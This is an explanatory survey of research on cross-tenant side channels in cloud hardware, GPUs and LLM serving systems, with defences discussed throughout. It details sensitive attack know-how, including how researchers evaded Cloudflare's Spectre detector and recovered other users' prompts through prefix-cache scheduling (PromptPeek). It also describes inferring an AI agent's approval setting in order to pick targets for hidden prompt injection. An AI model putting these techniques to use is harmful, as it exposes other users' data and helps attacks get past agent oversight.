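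Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during several months of development and testing, although Google had run a system to detect certain L1TF attacks since 2018. Google agreed that the attack directly threatened its customers and paid the researchers $151,515. SecurityWeek reported that this was the first award at the highest tier of Google's cloud bounty program.

### Why the attack stopped short on Amazon's cloud

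Amazon's hypervisor contained the same fragment, and the attack read the hypervisor's memory as accurately as on a standard Linux machine. The researchers could see that other VMs were running but could not read their contents, because AWS had removed customers' memory from the hypervisor's address space, a technique known as secret hiding.

This mitigation resembles KPTI, but it restricts the hypervisor's address space instead of the attacker's. The attack needed the hypervisor to load the secret into the cache. If the hypervisor has no virtual address for a customer's memory, it cannot load that memory even transiently, whatever number the attacker supplies.

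AWS had deployed secret hiding before the researchers reported their attack. CyberScoop reported that Amazon had sponsored part of the research. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi stated that the attack did not put guest data on the Nitro system at risk. The researchers, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025), were more cautious in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*. They explained that some of the hypervisor's records about a victim VM were missing from its main memory map but still readable through another part of its address space. They did not check whether customers' data also remained in places such as the buffers for disk and network traffic. They also warned that the hypervisor's own data could help an attacker exploit other bugs.

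Google responded by deploying address space isolation on its affected machines. The hypervisor normally runs with a restricted address space that leaves out sensitive data. It switches to the full address space, and has to apply high-overhead protections, only when it needs that data. This avoids much of the overhead if the hypervisor seldom needs sensitive data. Google engineers had been working on this before the attack. Weisse, Shahid and colleagues argued in *Address Space Isolation* that existing defenses either had high overhead or were incomplete.

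Both companies also installed a Linux patch that fixes the array lookup used in the attack. Google had tried to remove all such code fragments from KVM in 2020 but missed this one. According to the disclosure report, removing them provides "zero security guarantees" because developers constantly add new ones and no tool can find them all.

### Thousands of customers in one process

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' JavaScript programs in data centers close to their users. Cloudflare's *Security model* explains that each machine has to host many thousands of these programs and switch between them thousands of times per second. In a load test described in *Dynamic Process Isolation* (Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, 2021), typical programs needed two to five times as much memory and eight times as much processor time when each had its own process. Cloudflare instead put the programs in one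 process and relied on V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, to keep each program within its own memory.

Spectre can bypass V8's checks during speculative execution. Separate page tables cannot protect programs in the same process from each other, because they share one address space. Browser makers responded by giving each website its own process. Cloudflare tried to stop attackers from measuring time. It froze each program's clock while the program was computing and prevented programs from running a second thread that could act as a timer by counting.

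In 2021, Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, who included a Cloudflare engineer, got around this by using a clock on another computer. The attacking program sent a message to a timing server before and after each measurement. The delay from one cache miss is far too short to measure this way, so the program repeated the transient read 250,000 times for each bit. The researchers estimated that the attack could leak 120 bits per hour, or a 128-bit key in 64 minutes.

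This was a best case for the attacker. The researchers used a local copy of the Workers software, with the timing server on the same machine. They assumed the attacker knew where the secret was and that every transient read worked, although only 54% did in their tests. Cloudflare's default 50-millisecond limit on running time would have prevented the attack, but the company was considering higher limits. Cloudflare called the attack's speed "pretty slow" but still fast enough to be a problem.

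### A detector for Spectre

The same 2021 paper introduced a detector, Dynamic Process Isolation, which Cloudflare deployed. It moves suspicious programs into their own processes and leaves the rest together. A false alarm therefore slows a program but does not stop it.

The detector uses counters built into the processor. A Spectre attack spends most of its time in a small loop with many branches. The loop occupies few pages of memory, so the processor seldom consults the TLB for program code. An ordinary program runs more varied code and causes more of these lookups. The detector therefore divides the number of branches by the number of these lookups and flags any program with a ratio above 4,096. On Cloudflare's production machines, this flagged 0.61% of programs and added about 2% overhead. It also caught the researchers' own attack and all 13 working sample attacks they tried.

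The researchers considered how an attacker might lower the ratio. Repeating each read fewer times brought it below the threshold but slowed the attack to about one bit per hour. Running extra code between measurements also lowered the ratio, by causing more TLB accesses. This worked for a program in machine code, but the attack failed in JavaScript because V8 did not optimize a program with so much added code. The researchers concluded that the detector gave statistically the same security as running every program in a separate process.

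### From two bits a minute to twelve a second

Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, repeated the test on Cloudflare's production machines with all defenses active. They stole a JSON Web Token, which proves to a website that a user has logged in, from a victim program they had written. The attack read up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the 2021 speed, with 99.16% accuracy. At that rate, a 1,000-character token (8,000 bits) would take about 11 minutes to read, compared with 67 hours at the 2021 speed. About 67 bits would be wrong on the first reading, so the attacker would need to reread parts of the token.

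Much of the gain came from a better way to amplify the signal. The researchers exploited how the level 1 cache chooses what to evict. With the right sequence of reads, a single cached line could cause a long series of further misses. An interruption from another program would end the series, so they repeated the procedure and added up the delays. The difference between a 0 and a 1 grew from nanoseconds to about 1.2 milliseconds, large enough to detect with an outside clock after 5 to 40 measurements.

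Getting an attacker's program onto the same machine as the victim's can take hundreds of launches on an ordinary cloud, but it was easy on Cloudflare Workers. Cloudflare runs a program on whichever machine receives the request for it, so an attacker's program could usually start the victim's program in the same process by sending it a request. Schwarzl and Pedersen add in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that an attacker could choose a data center where it was night and the machines were less busy.

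The researchers also chose favorable conditions. They measured at night, with processors 10% to 25% busy, and kept the attacker and victim on one chosen machine. Cloudflare's staff supplied the address to read in the test that produced the accuracy figure, though the researchers report similar accuracy for the token. The attack failed more often when the machine was busy, but a 0 and a 1 remained distinguishable throughout 28 hours of measurements.

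### Why the detector missed it

The detector moved a program to its own process only after the program's current run ended. Cloudflare normally limited a run to 30 seconds of processor time, but a feature for long-lived programs such as chat services renewed that allowance with each incoming message, so the attacker could keep one run going for anywhere from five to more than 20 hours and finish stealing the secret before the detector could act.

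The attack also stayed below the detector's threshold. It constantly exchanged messages with its clock, and handling them ran a lot of networking code, which increased the number of TLB accesses. This kind of dilution had failed in 2021, but now the attacker did not have to add the extra code to the JavaScript program.

The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) pointed out that Cloudflare's blog post and the research paper explain the failure differently. The blog post attributes it to a limitation in how Cloudflare had implemented the detector. The paper concludes that both weaknesses are fundamental limitations of the approach, although it also calls them "implementation flaws". Schwarzl and Pedersen, who work at Cloudflare, wrote the blog post and part of the paper.

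Acting only at the end of a run was a design choice that Cloudflare could change, and it has since improved how the detector handles long runs. The ratio is harder to fix because attackers decide how much networking their programs do, so they can dilute any signal that depends on it. Cloudflare is now investigating whether the repeated exchanges with a clock could serve as a warning sign.

### What Cloudflare added

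Cloudflare also made other customers' memory harder to reach. It adopted V8's sandbox, which replaces many full memory addresses with offsets that can only point within a limited region. The researchers' code no longer worked when they tested it locally with the sandbox on. But V8's developers have not yet converted every kind of object, and other Spectre variants may still work.

In September 2025, Cloudflare added memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels each page of memory with a number. A program can read a page only if it holds the matching key, and the processor enforces this for transient reads too. The 2021 paper had called the feature impractical because processors offer only 16 keys and Cloudflare had thousands of programs to separate.

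About 12 keys are available for this purpose. If Cloudflare assigned them at random, an attacker's key would differ from a given victim's 11 times out of 12, so the keys would block about 92% of attempts. But an attacker with many possible victims needs to match only one of them. With eight victims, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − (11/12)^8, or about 50%.

Cloudflare closes this gap by combining the keys with the sandbox. It rotates the keys so that no two sandboxes within 32 GiB of each other share one. An offset can reach at most 8 GiB, so a stray read lands either in the attacker's own sandbox or in memory with a different key. An attacker who finds a way to use full addresses could still reach more distant sandboxes with the same key, and one who can run arbitrary machine code might change which keys the program can use.

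### Putting secrets out of reach

Like the spot mitigations for L1TF, Cloudflare's first defenses relied on assumptions about how an attack would work, which can become outdated even if the defense doesn't change. Freezing its clocks would work only if any outside clock was too imprecise for an attack, and its detector relied on attacks having an unusually high proportion of branches.

Failed detection also makes it harder to tell whether anyone else has used an attack. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw over three years, but for much of that time its detector would have missed this version of the attack.

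Secret hiding at AWS depended less on the attacker's method. It would have worked equally well against a different half-Spectre fragment, provided that AWS had removed all the data that needed hiding. That is difficult because a hypervisor has to handle some customer data. Hertogh and colleagues discuss a more thorough separation, running the hypervisor on different cores from the VMs. This would have stopped their attack and also protected the hypervisor's own data, but the designers of this separation did not report how it performs with more than one VM.

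Cloudflare's customers could keep passwords and tokens outside the shared process with a system called LeakLess, which stores them in a separate module that inserts them into outgoing requests when needed. However, developers have to mark each secret by hand, and Schwarzl and colleagues point out that an entire request may be sensitive. A program that has to process a user's private text cannot keep that text in another module.

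## Side channels in GPUs and the machines around them

Cloud customers can rent a share of a GPU, or a whole GPU in a server that others also use. Either way, an attacker can learn something about another customer's workload. The timing attacks published so far have recovered fairly coarse facts, such as the length of a model's answer.

### How a GPU differs from a CPU

GPUs run far more threads than CPUs. NVIDIA's H100 has 132 processing blocks, and each runs threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. An attacker can use these threads to monitor hundreds of cache or TLB sets at once. But a group finishes a step only when its slowest thread does, so if each thread in a group times a different address, the attacker learns only the longest delay.

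Programs on a GPU normally take turns. Jin and colleagues measured the turns that vGPU gave to VMs on an NVIDIA A10 and found that most lasted about 2 milliseconds. The attacker's program cannot run during the victim's turn, so the attacker can observe only the combined effect of everything the victim did. This rules out attacks that depend on two programs competing for a resource at the same moment.

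GPU programs also work through large amounts of data. The A10 has a 6 MB level 2 cache, while each VM typically has 4 to 12 GB of the GPU's memory. A victim can easily replace the entire cache in one turn, and the attacker then learns only that the victim was busy. The formula that assigns addresses to the sets of this cache also remains unknown, although researchers have tried to work it out.

Spectre and Meltdown exploit instructions that a CPU runs early, while waiting for memory, and later cancels. A GPU can switch to another group of threads whose data has arrived, so it gains less from running instructions early. The host CPU in a GPU server is still exposed to these attacks. It runs the GPU's driver and launches the GPU's work, and users' prompts normally pass through its memory. An attack such as L1TF Reloaded could read that memory if the server had an affected Intel chip and lacked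 the later fixes.

### Earlier GPU attacks

Ober (2018) reports in *New attacks on graphics processors endanger user privacy* that Hoda Naghibijouybari and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, were the first to show how easily attackers could use a GPU to spy on web activity, steal passwords and break into cloud applications. Attacks that identified websites this way generally needed malicious software on the victim's computer.

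Later work moved to servers and data-center GPUs. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) attacked systems with several GPUs, where direct links let a program on one GPU compete for the level 2 cache of another. In 2023, Zhang, Allen and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's GPUs assign addresses to TLB sets. They found that MIG slices shared the last-level TLB, and they used this sharing to tell which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbor was running. *Veiled Pathways* described four more sources of leakage in the part of the GPU outside its computing cores, which includes its memory and its links to the host and other GPUs.

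In 2024, researchers at Trail of Bits disclosed a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals. Some GPUs did not clear a small, fast memory between programs, so the next program could read what the previous one had left there, including data from an LLM, without measuring any timing. Clearing the memory between programs removes this leak, but the timing leaks remain as long as tenants share the hardware.

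### Website identification across vGPUs

Jin and colleagues knew of no earlier side-channel attack between VMs that shared a GPU through vGPU. Microsoft Azure and several other clouds sell such VMs, mostly with shares of an A10. The researchers put an A10 in their own server and gave each VM 8 GB of the GPU's memory, as much as one of Azure's VM types gets.

They attacked the last-level TLB rather than the level 2 cache. Each TLB entry covers a large area of memory, so a victim's turn on the GPU is less likely to replace every entry, and the 2023 work had already shown how to find the TLB's sets. vGPU made the attack easier by giving a program the same virtual addresses every time it ran, so repeated runs of a workload left similar patterns.

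The main obstacle was memory. The A10's last-level TLB has 256 sets of eight entries, and each entry holds the translations for 16 pages. CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general-purpose GPU programs, uses 2 MB pages, so one entry covers 32 MB. An attacker who wanted to fill every set would need

256 × 8 × 32 MB = 64 GB,

eight times as much as the VM had. Jin and colleagues found that the graphics system Vulkan uses 64 kB pages, and that a CUDA program can import memory from Vulkan without changing the page size. Each entry then covers 1 MB, so 2 GB is enough.

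The attacker's program carries out Prime+Probe across turns. It fills all 256 sets, then reads the GPU's clock in a tight loop. A sudden jump in the clock shows that another VM has just had a turn. The program then probes the sets and primes them again. One round takes about 0.1 milliseconds, while the shortest turn the researchers measured lasted about 1 millisecond.

A program that draws complex graphics uses nearly every set in a single turn, so knowing whether the victim used a set reveals little. The researchers therefore measured how many of the eight entries in each set the victim had evicted. The attacker's program rereads its entries from newest to oldest. If it started with the oldest, each miss would evict another of its own entries, and the count would be wrong. The program also empties the level 2 cache before waiting, because a TLB miss takes less time when the cache still holds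 the relevant part of the page table. In one comparison, emptying the cache reduced the standard deviation of the probe time from 2,845 cycles to 157.

Jin and colleagues recorded the TLB while a browser opened 100 sites in a VM they used for training. They trained an image-recognition network on these recordings to identify the sites, then tested it on 20 visits to each site from the victim's VM. It identified the correct site 91% of the time. It made no mistakes on 44 of the sites, but was right only 45% of the time on the two hardest. The network only had to choose among the 100 sites it was trained on, so it would probably do worse on a victim who could visit any site.

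The team also used the attack to cheat at Counter-Strike 2, a shooting game in which players hide behind walls to ambush each other. The attacker moves a character near a suspected hiding place but keeps it out of sight behind the wall. If the victim is there, the game has to check whether the attacker's character is visible. The game does not draw the hidden character, but the check slightly changes which TLB entries the game uses. The researchers tested six hiding places on each of four maps, and the attack identified the right one every time.

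NVIDIA decided that the leak was not a bug and lifted its embargo on the findings in March 2025. It told the researchers that newer GPU designs would isolate the TLB better. For existing GPUs, NVIDIA could change the vGPU software to flush the TLB after each turn. Every program would then have to look up its translations again, and Jin and colleagues thought this might be too slow for production use.

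### Signals between MIG slices

MIG separates tenants more strictly than vGPU does. Its slices run at the same time, and each has its own processing blocks, memory channels and part of the level 2 cache. NVIDIA also plans to use MIG for confidential computing, which is meant to protect a customer's data even from the cloud provider. NVIDIA states in its documentation that the design mitigates cache attacks.

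In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) tested this separation on an H100. They confirmed that a program in one slice could not evict another slice's cache lines. But when a program in one slice repeatedly launched GPU jobs, NVIDIA's performance profiler showed tens of thousands of extra cache requests in another. Nearly all of them were memory barriers, which make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. Barriers from one slice also affected the parts of the cache that belonged to the others. Intel's CAT had a similar gap because it left the cache directory undivided.

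An ordinary cloud customer usually cannot use the profiler, so the researchers looked for a change in timing. They found a special type of read that took 0.7% longer while a program in another slice was launching jobs. The difference was only about 11 cycles out of roughly 1,600, but it was steady enough to detect.

LLM software rarely issues such barriers itself, but starting a job on the GPU triggers them, and generating text takes a long series of jobs. The pattern of barriers differs between models and between the prefill and decode phases. An attacker in another slice can therefore identify the model and use the length of each phase to estimate how many tokens are in the prompt and the answer. Gu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also use these token counts to help guess the topic. They did not test MIG together with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not yet released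 the necessary driver.

Other attacks on MIG do not use the cache. MIGraine exploits competition between slices when the GPU handles page faults, which occur when a program needs a page that is not in memory. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a leak on machines that closely integrate the CPU and GPU, where the hardware helps move pages between CPU and GPU memory.

### An agent's approval setting

Programs within the same MIG slice have much less protection from each other. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) attacked an AI agent, an LLM that can take actions such as sending messages or changing files. The agent's instructions told it either to ask for approval before any consequential action or to act without asking. An attacker who knows which agents act without approval can choose better targets for malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails.

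The agent used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The choice of experts depends on the text before the token, including the approval rule. The rule was already in the KV cache when the measurements began, but it still affected which experts processed the user's request. Because the software ran each chosen expert as separate work on the GPU, the choice affected the running time.

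The attacker's program timed its own short jobs, which took longer when the GPU switched to the agent in between. It first recorded how the GPU behaved under both settings for every request in the test. It then compared new recordings with these and chose the closer match. In a test with 120 scenarios on one A100, it reached 94% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two settings), compared with 50% for guessing. Across a wider set of tests, it was right 89% of the time even when the agent made the same decision under both settings.

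The attack worked only when both programs shared a whole GPU or one MIG slice. A timing program in the neighboring slice or on a separate GPU detected no activity. The attacker also knew each request and the order they arrived in, and nobody else was using the GPU.

An operator would probably notice the attack, because it raised the agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. Measuring less often lowered the median to 3.8 seconds but reduced accuracy to 62.5%. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues moved the approval rule out of the model's instructions and into another program that applied it afterward. Their timing method could no longer identify the setting.

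### Timing host memory from another GPU

A tenant with a whole GPU still shares parts of the server. Song and colleagues used one GPU to time a neighbor's use of host memory. GPUs can read and write this memory directly, and a unit called the IOMMU translates their addresses and blocks unauthorized access. The IOMMU caches recent translations and looks up the rest in tables in host memory.

In the researchers' workstation, the two GPUs had separate IOMMUs and translation caches, but all their traffic to host memory went through the same memory controller. The attacker's program repeatedly read its own data in host memory and timed each read. The reads slowed down when the neighbor was writing to host memory.

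Song and colleagues changed one condition at a time to find the cause.

| Comparison | Slowdown of the attacker's reads |
|---|---|
| Neighbor writes 4 GB/s to a large area of memory instead of a small one | 80 ns |
| IOMMU on, then off, then on again | 70–79 ns, then none, then 70 ns |
| Neighbor writes to host memory, or only reads from it | 80 ns, or less than 1 ns |
| Neighbor uses the same memory controller, or a different one | 336 ns, or 0.3 ns |

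Writing at the same rate had little effect when the neighbor reused a small area of memory, so the amount of data alone does not explain the delay. A larger area has more pages and so requires more address lookups. The delay also disappeared when the IOMMU was off. The researchers concluded that the neighbor's lookups were competing with the attacker's reads at the memory controller. They could not observe the lookups directly or repeat the IOMMU test on their other two servers, so the role of the lookups is less certain than that of the controller. Turning the IOMMU off would be a poor defense, because the IOMMU also keeps each GPU out of other tenants' memory.

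### Answer lengths and refusals

The LLM victims kept part of the model in host memory, a way to run models too large for the GPU. Generating text caused steady writes to host memory, so the attacker could estimate the length of an answer from how long the reads stayed slow. Song and colleagues calibrated the attack on one run of the victim's software and tested it on a new run. The estimated and actual lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means the attacker put all the answers in the right order by length.

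That figure comes from tests in which the researchers set the length of each answer and the attack separated the requests correctly. For the three larger models, the attack separated requests correctly in only six of nine new runs. When answers ended naturally instead of at a set length, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. Requests less than about a second apart also merged into one signal. A busy service handles many requests at once, so the attack in its present form could not measure individual answers there.

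The researchers used the same signal to detect refusals, since a model that declines a request often gives a short answer. This could tell the attacker that another tenant had asked for something the model considered forbidden. The results depended on the model:

| Victim model | Balanced accuracy in detecting refusals |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.955 in one run with 44 prompts |
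| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs; a third failed |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No better than guessing in one run; two others failed |
| Mistral, 7 billion | No usable signal |

Mistral usually answered forbidden requests at full length, so there was no difference to detect. The length and refusal attacks also needed the host memory to be under load. An attacker can create that load, but only by using some of their own resources.

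### The serving system that did not leak

Song and colleagues also attacked a more typical production setup, in which vLLM ran a model with 7 billion parameters and LMCache stored part of the KV cache in host memory. They tried to provoke a leak in four ways: sending requests that mostly reused the cache, sending requests that never reused it, having the server process 48 requests at once, and making the storage area very small. In all four tests, the attacker did no better than guessing at whether the model was active.

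With 48 requests, LMCache's writes to host memory reached 8.47 GB/s, and artificial writes in that range had leaked clearly, so the peak rate does not explain the failure. But LMCache wrote for only about 16 milliseconds at a time and then paused. In tests with artificial traffic, the researchers found no leak when the average rate was below about 2 GB/s.

Another serving engine, SGLang, did leak when it kept some of its model in host memory. It wrote about 6 GB/s almost continuously, and the attacker's length estimates correlated with the true values at 0.996. This test ran on a different server, so the comparison does not prove that steady writing caused the leak, but it suggests that the risk depends more on how a service uses host memory than on which engine it runs. A company that saves money by keeping much of its model in host memory may be more exposed than one whose models fit on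 the GPU.

Providers can prevent this attack by placing tenants on separate memory controllers. The victim can also use a constant 256 MiB of host memory whatever it is doing. In an artificial test, this reduced the attacker to guessing, but the researchers did not measure how much it would slow a real service.

### Why the text stays hidden

These timing attacks revealed whether a model was active, which model it was, roughly how much text it handled and, for one agent, which of two rules it followed. None recovered the words of a prompt or an answer, partly because they measure slowly. The vGPU attack took about 3 milliseconds per round, while the attack on Google Cloud Run followed a pattern of memory accesses about 2.4 microseconds apart, an interval more than 1,000 times shorter. Song and colleagues had to combine readings over half a second to detect activity on their workstation. A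 service that generates 50 tokens per second would produce 25 in that time.

The attackers also chose from short lists, such as 100 websites or two approval settings, and could record each possibility in advance. Nobody can record every possible prompt in advance. Attacks on cryptographic keys combined repeated measurements, but a user may send a particular prompt only once. The words of a prompt may affect the numbers in a calculation more than the order of its steps or the memory addresses it reads. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, since the text determines which experts run.

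### Corrupting a neighbor's memory

An attacker who can change data in GPU memory may not need to infer anything from timing. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight flipped bits on an RTX A6000, which has GDDR6 memory, but none on an A100, which has HBM2e memory, or on a laptop's RTX 3080, which also has GDDR6. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the A6000's page tables. An ordinary program could then read and change all of the GPU's memory, including other programs' cryptographic keys and model weights, and take control of the host computer even with the IOMMU on. That attack assumed that error correction was off, and NVIDIA recommends turning it on. But in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused so many errors that they could take over an A6000 with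 error correction on. In some cases the GPU detected an error that it could not correct but kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data. GPUThor flipped bits on all four GPU models tested, which all have GDDR6 memory. When *GPUBreach* appeared in May 2026, nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on the HBM memory common in larger data-center GPUs. A defense against Rowhammer can itself leak information. In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one to build side channels in GPU memory.

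## Timing differences created by LLM serving software

The GPU attacks needed a program on the victim's server. But if a service shares a prefix cache across accounts, an attacker who can only send requests may learn what other customers have asked. This leak closely resembles Flush+Reload.

### Prefix caching compared with Flush+Reload

A serving engine divides each prompt into blocks of tokens and gives every block a key. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes how the keys form a chain:

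key of block j = H(key of block j − 1, tokens in block j).

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short number that is practically unique to it. Each key therefore stands for all the text up to the end of its block. When a new prompt arrives, the engine looks up its keys in order, reuses the stored blocks until the first miss, and computes the rest. Two customers who send the same text produce the same keys unless the operator adds a customer identifier.

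The table compares the two techniques. The prefix-caching figures come from Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*.

| | Flush+Reload | Prefix caching |
|---|---|---|
| Shared object | A memory page with program code | Stored KV-cache blocks |
| Smallest unit | A 64-byte line | A block of tokens (16 in vLLM) |
| Evidence of earlier use | A fast read | A short time to first token |
| How long the evidence lasts | Until someone flushes or evicts the line | About 5 minutes to 24 hours at commercial providers |
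| How the attacker resets the test | Flushes the line | Cannot remove a single chosen entry |

In Flush+Reload, the shared lines hold public code, and the attacker infers the secret from the order in which the victim uses them. A prefix-cache key depends on the victim's text, so a hit confirms that someone sent that text. But the attacker has to guess the text, and the guess must match from the first token to the end of a block. Suppose the attacker knows a customer form with two blanks, each with 1,000 possible values. If the blanks fall in different blocks, the attacker can test them one after the other with at most 2,000 guesses, but if they share a block, it could take up to a million.

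The last row of the table matters most. A timed read in Flush+Reload also loads the line into the cache, but the attacker can flush it and try again. A request to a language model likewise stores its text in the KV cache, so a second request with the same guess will be fast whether or not the victim sent that text. The attacker could push the entry out by filling the memory with other text, but that would probably remove the victim's entry too, so in practice the attacker can measure each guess only once.

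### How large the signal is

One measurement can be enough because the timing differences are large. On a server with an NVIDIA L40S GPU and a model of 8 billion parameters, Sun and Xiao found that a hit on 1,024 tokens saved about 68 milliseconds and a hit on 4,096 tokens saved about 300 milliseconds. On the Intel server chip described earlier, a last-level cache hit saves about 98 nanoseconds compared with main memory. The 1,024-token hit saved roughly 700,000 times as much.

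The sample-size formula for network timing, n ≈ 21.6 (s/D)², estimates how many measurements an attacker needs to detect a timing difference D when response times have standard deviation s. If a cache hit saves 50 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 10 milliseconds, n is 0.86, so one measurement is enough. Detecting a 1-microsecond difference with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond would require 21.6 million measurements.

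Short matches are much harder to detect. If the time saved is proportional to the length of the match, a single 16-token block saves about 1 millisecond. With the same 10 milliseconds of noise, the attacker would need about 2,000 measurements but gets only one. Sun and Xiao measured success as "advantage", the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of answering "cached" when it is not. Perfect detection scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. For a 16-token hit on an idle server, timing the response to the attacker's guess gave an advantage of only 0.07.

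Other customers' requests also add noise, often more than the network does. When the server ran at a quarter to half of its capacity, a 1,024-token cache hit changed the median response time by 1 to 16 milliseconds, while the standard deviation was 43 to 91 milliseconds, and the advantage was at most 0.19. The example with 10 milliseconds of noise therefore applies to a quiet server.

### Recovering prompts from the order of replies

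Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, avoided this noise by looking at the order of replies, much as the HTTP/2 attack did. Their attack, PromptPeek, targeted the serving engine SGLang, which could match prefixes token by token. SGLang served the waiting request with the longest cached prefix first. A correct guess at the victim's next token matched one more token than a wrong guess, so it moved ahead in the queue. The attacker sent identical filler requests before and after the guesses. The fillers matched as many tokens as a correct guess would, so those at the back overtook the wrong guesses but not a correct one. A guess answered before the rear fillers was therefore right. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggested likely next tokens, and the attacker rebuilt the prompt one token at a time.

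The researchers tested PromptPeek on one A100 GPU running Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, using 1,333 prompts from three collections.

| What the attacker already knew | Average success rate | Guesses per token, by collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | 95% | 126–212 |
| The template, but not what the user filled in | 99% | 50–132 |
| The user's input and the model's answer, but not the template | 98% | 18–59 |

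The success rates include partial recoveries. With no prior knowledge, PromptPeek recovered 1,075 of the 1,333 prompts in full and part of another 236. The number of guesses per token also varied widely around the average. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. An attacker who knew the template of a fitness prompt recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses.

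These counts leave out the filler requests. The method needs more than 16 fillers before each group of guesses and more than 16 after it, and the tests behind these counts sent guesses one at a time, so the 60 guesses would have taken more than 2,000 requests in total. Those tests also had only one other user. In a separate simulation, the attack recovered nearly whole prompts with up to 200 users, who together sent about 0.7 requests per second. As more users filled the memory, it recovered shorter pieces. Wu and colleagues did not test the attack on a public service, where a router might send the guesses to a different copy of the model. The scheduling rule has also changed since then, and the SGLang version that Sun and Xiao examined in 2026 served requests in order of arrival by default.

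### An audit of commercial services

Commercial services shared caches between customers. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent a prompt that began with the same 4,750 letters. The researchers collected 250 response times for these partly repeated prompts and 250 for entirely new ones, then tested whether the two sets differed. They required a difference that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests. For chat models, the largest tests cost only $1.69 to $8.44 each.

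Researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. At OpenAI and Azure, that model converts text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared their caches only within an organization. The researchers reported the results to the providers, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or documenting their policies. OpenAI fixed its model before the researchers published their results.

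Gu and colleagues could not recover prompts token by token because they could not reliably detect one additional matching token or repeat a measurement without hitting their own cached text. Their audit avoided both problems by using long prompts and fresh random letters for every trial. It showed that an attacker could check a long guess at a prompt on a real service, a much weaker attack than PromptPeek.

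### Speed that depends on the text

A victim's own response time can reveal a secret even with separate caches. Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The user receives the accepted tokens almost together, and the software discards the draft from the first rejected token onward. Predictable text therefore arrives faster.

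Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, studied an attacker who watches a user's encrypted traffic, for example from the same wireless network. The attacker needs a position on the network but no account to observe the victim. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests equally fast, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones.

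On five open-source systems, the attack distinguished medical from programming conversations with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy after several rounds of messages. On the ChatGPT website, using packet sizes as well as timing, it was about 80% accurate from a single response. Given a response in one of ten languages, it also identified the language 49% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These categories are broad, and the attacker had to record examples in advance, which could become outdated. After about a month, accuracy on GPT-3.5 suddenly fell to the level of guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

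A provider could stop this leak by sending tokens at a fixed rate, but the rate would have to be slow enough for text that is hard to predict, so users would lose the speedup from speculative decoding.

### Separate caches and selective sharing

For prefix caching, the counterpart of hardware partitioning is a separate cache for each customer. The operator adds a value called a salt to the first block's key:

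key of the first block = H(salt, tokens in the first block).

Every later key depends on the first, so two customers with different salts never have matching keys, even if they send the same text. A salt does not reserve memory as a hardware partition does. Customers still share the memory and the queue, so one may notice that another is busy, but not what text the other sent.

The performance lost by separating customers' caches depends on how much text the customers have in common. Chu and colleagues found that separate caches increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion. In one collection of conversations, 31% of the KV cache was reusable within a user's own requests and 9% between users. In a collection of task prompts, the figures were 0% and 63%. This variation may explain why researchers disagree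 about how much performance is lost. Gu and colleagues expected per-user caches to keep many of the benefits of sharing, while *CachePrune* (2026) concludes that per-user caches lose most of the efficiency gained from sharing.

Selective sharing is meant to recover some of that loss. SafeKV, which Chu and colleagues proposed in August 2025, initially treats every new block as private. Fixed rules, a small language model and, in doubtful cases, the main model then check each block for personal information, and SafeKV shares only the blocks that pass. Compared with separate caches, SafeKV cut the added delay by up to 40.58% and delivered up to 2.66 times the throughput. On average, the attacker failed to tell sensitive hits from misses in more than 94% of attempts.

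Cryptographic programmers know which bytes are the key, but SafeKV has to infer which text is sensitive. Its small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary examples but only about 50% on longer prompts whose context mattered. Harmless text can also reveal something private. Sun and Xiao tested a system that added Wikipedia passages to a user's question before sending it to the model. An attacker who knew when the victim asked, and had four candidate passages, identified which one had been added 85% to 97% of the time. A filter for personal information would probably not flag these passages, because they are public.

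### Why uniform response times fall short

Gu and colleagues suggested that a provider could delay responses to cache hits until they look like misses. Customers would lose the faster response, but the provider would still save GPU time. Chu and colleagues pointed out that some misses are very slow, so hiding hits among them would remove most of the time caching saves users.

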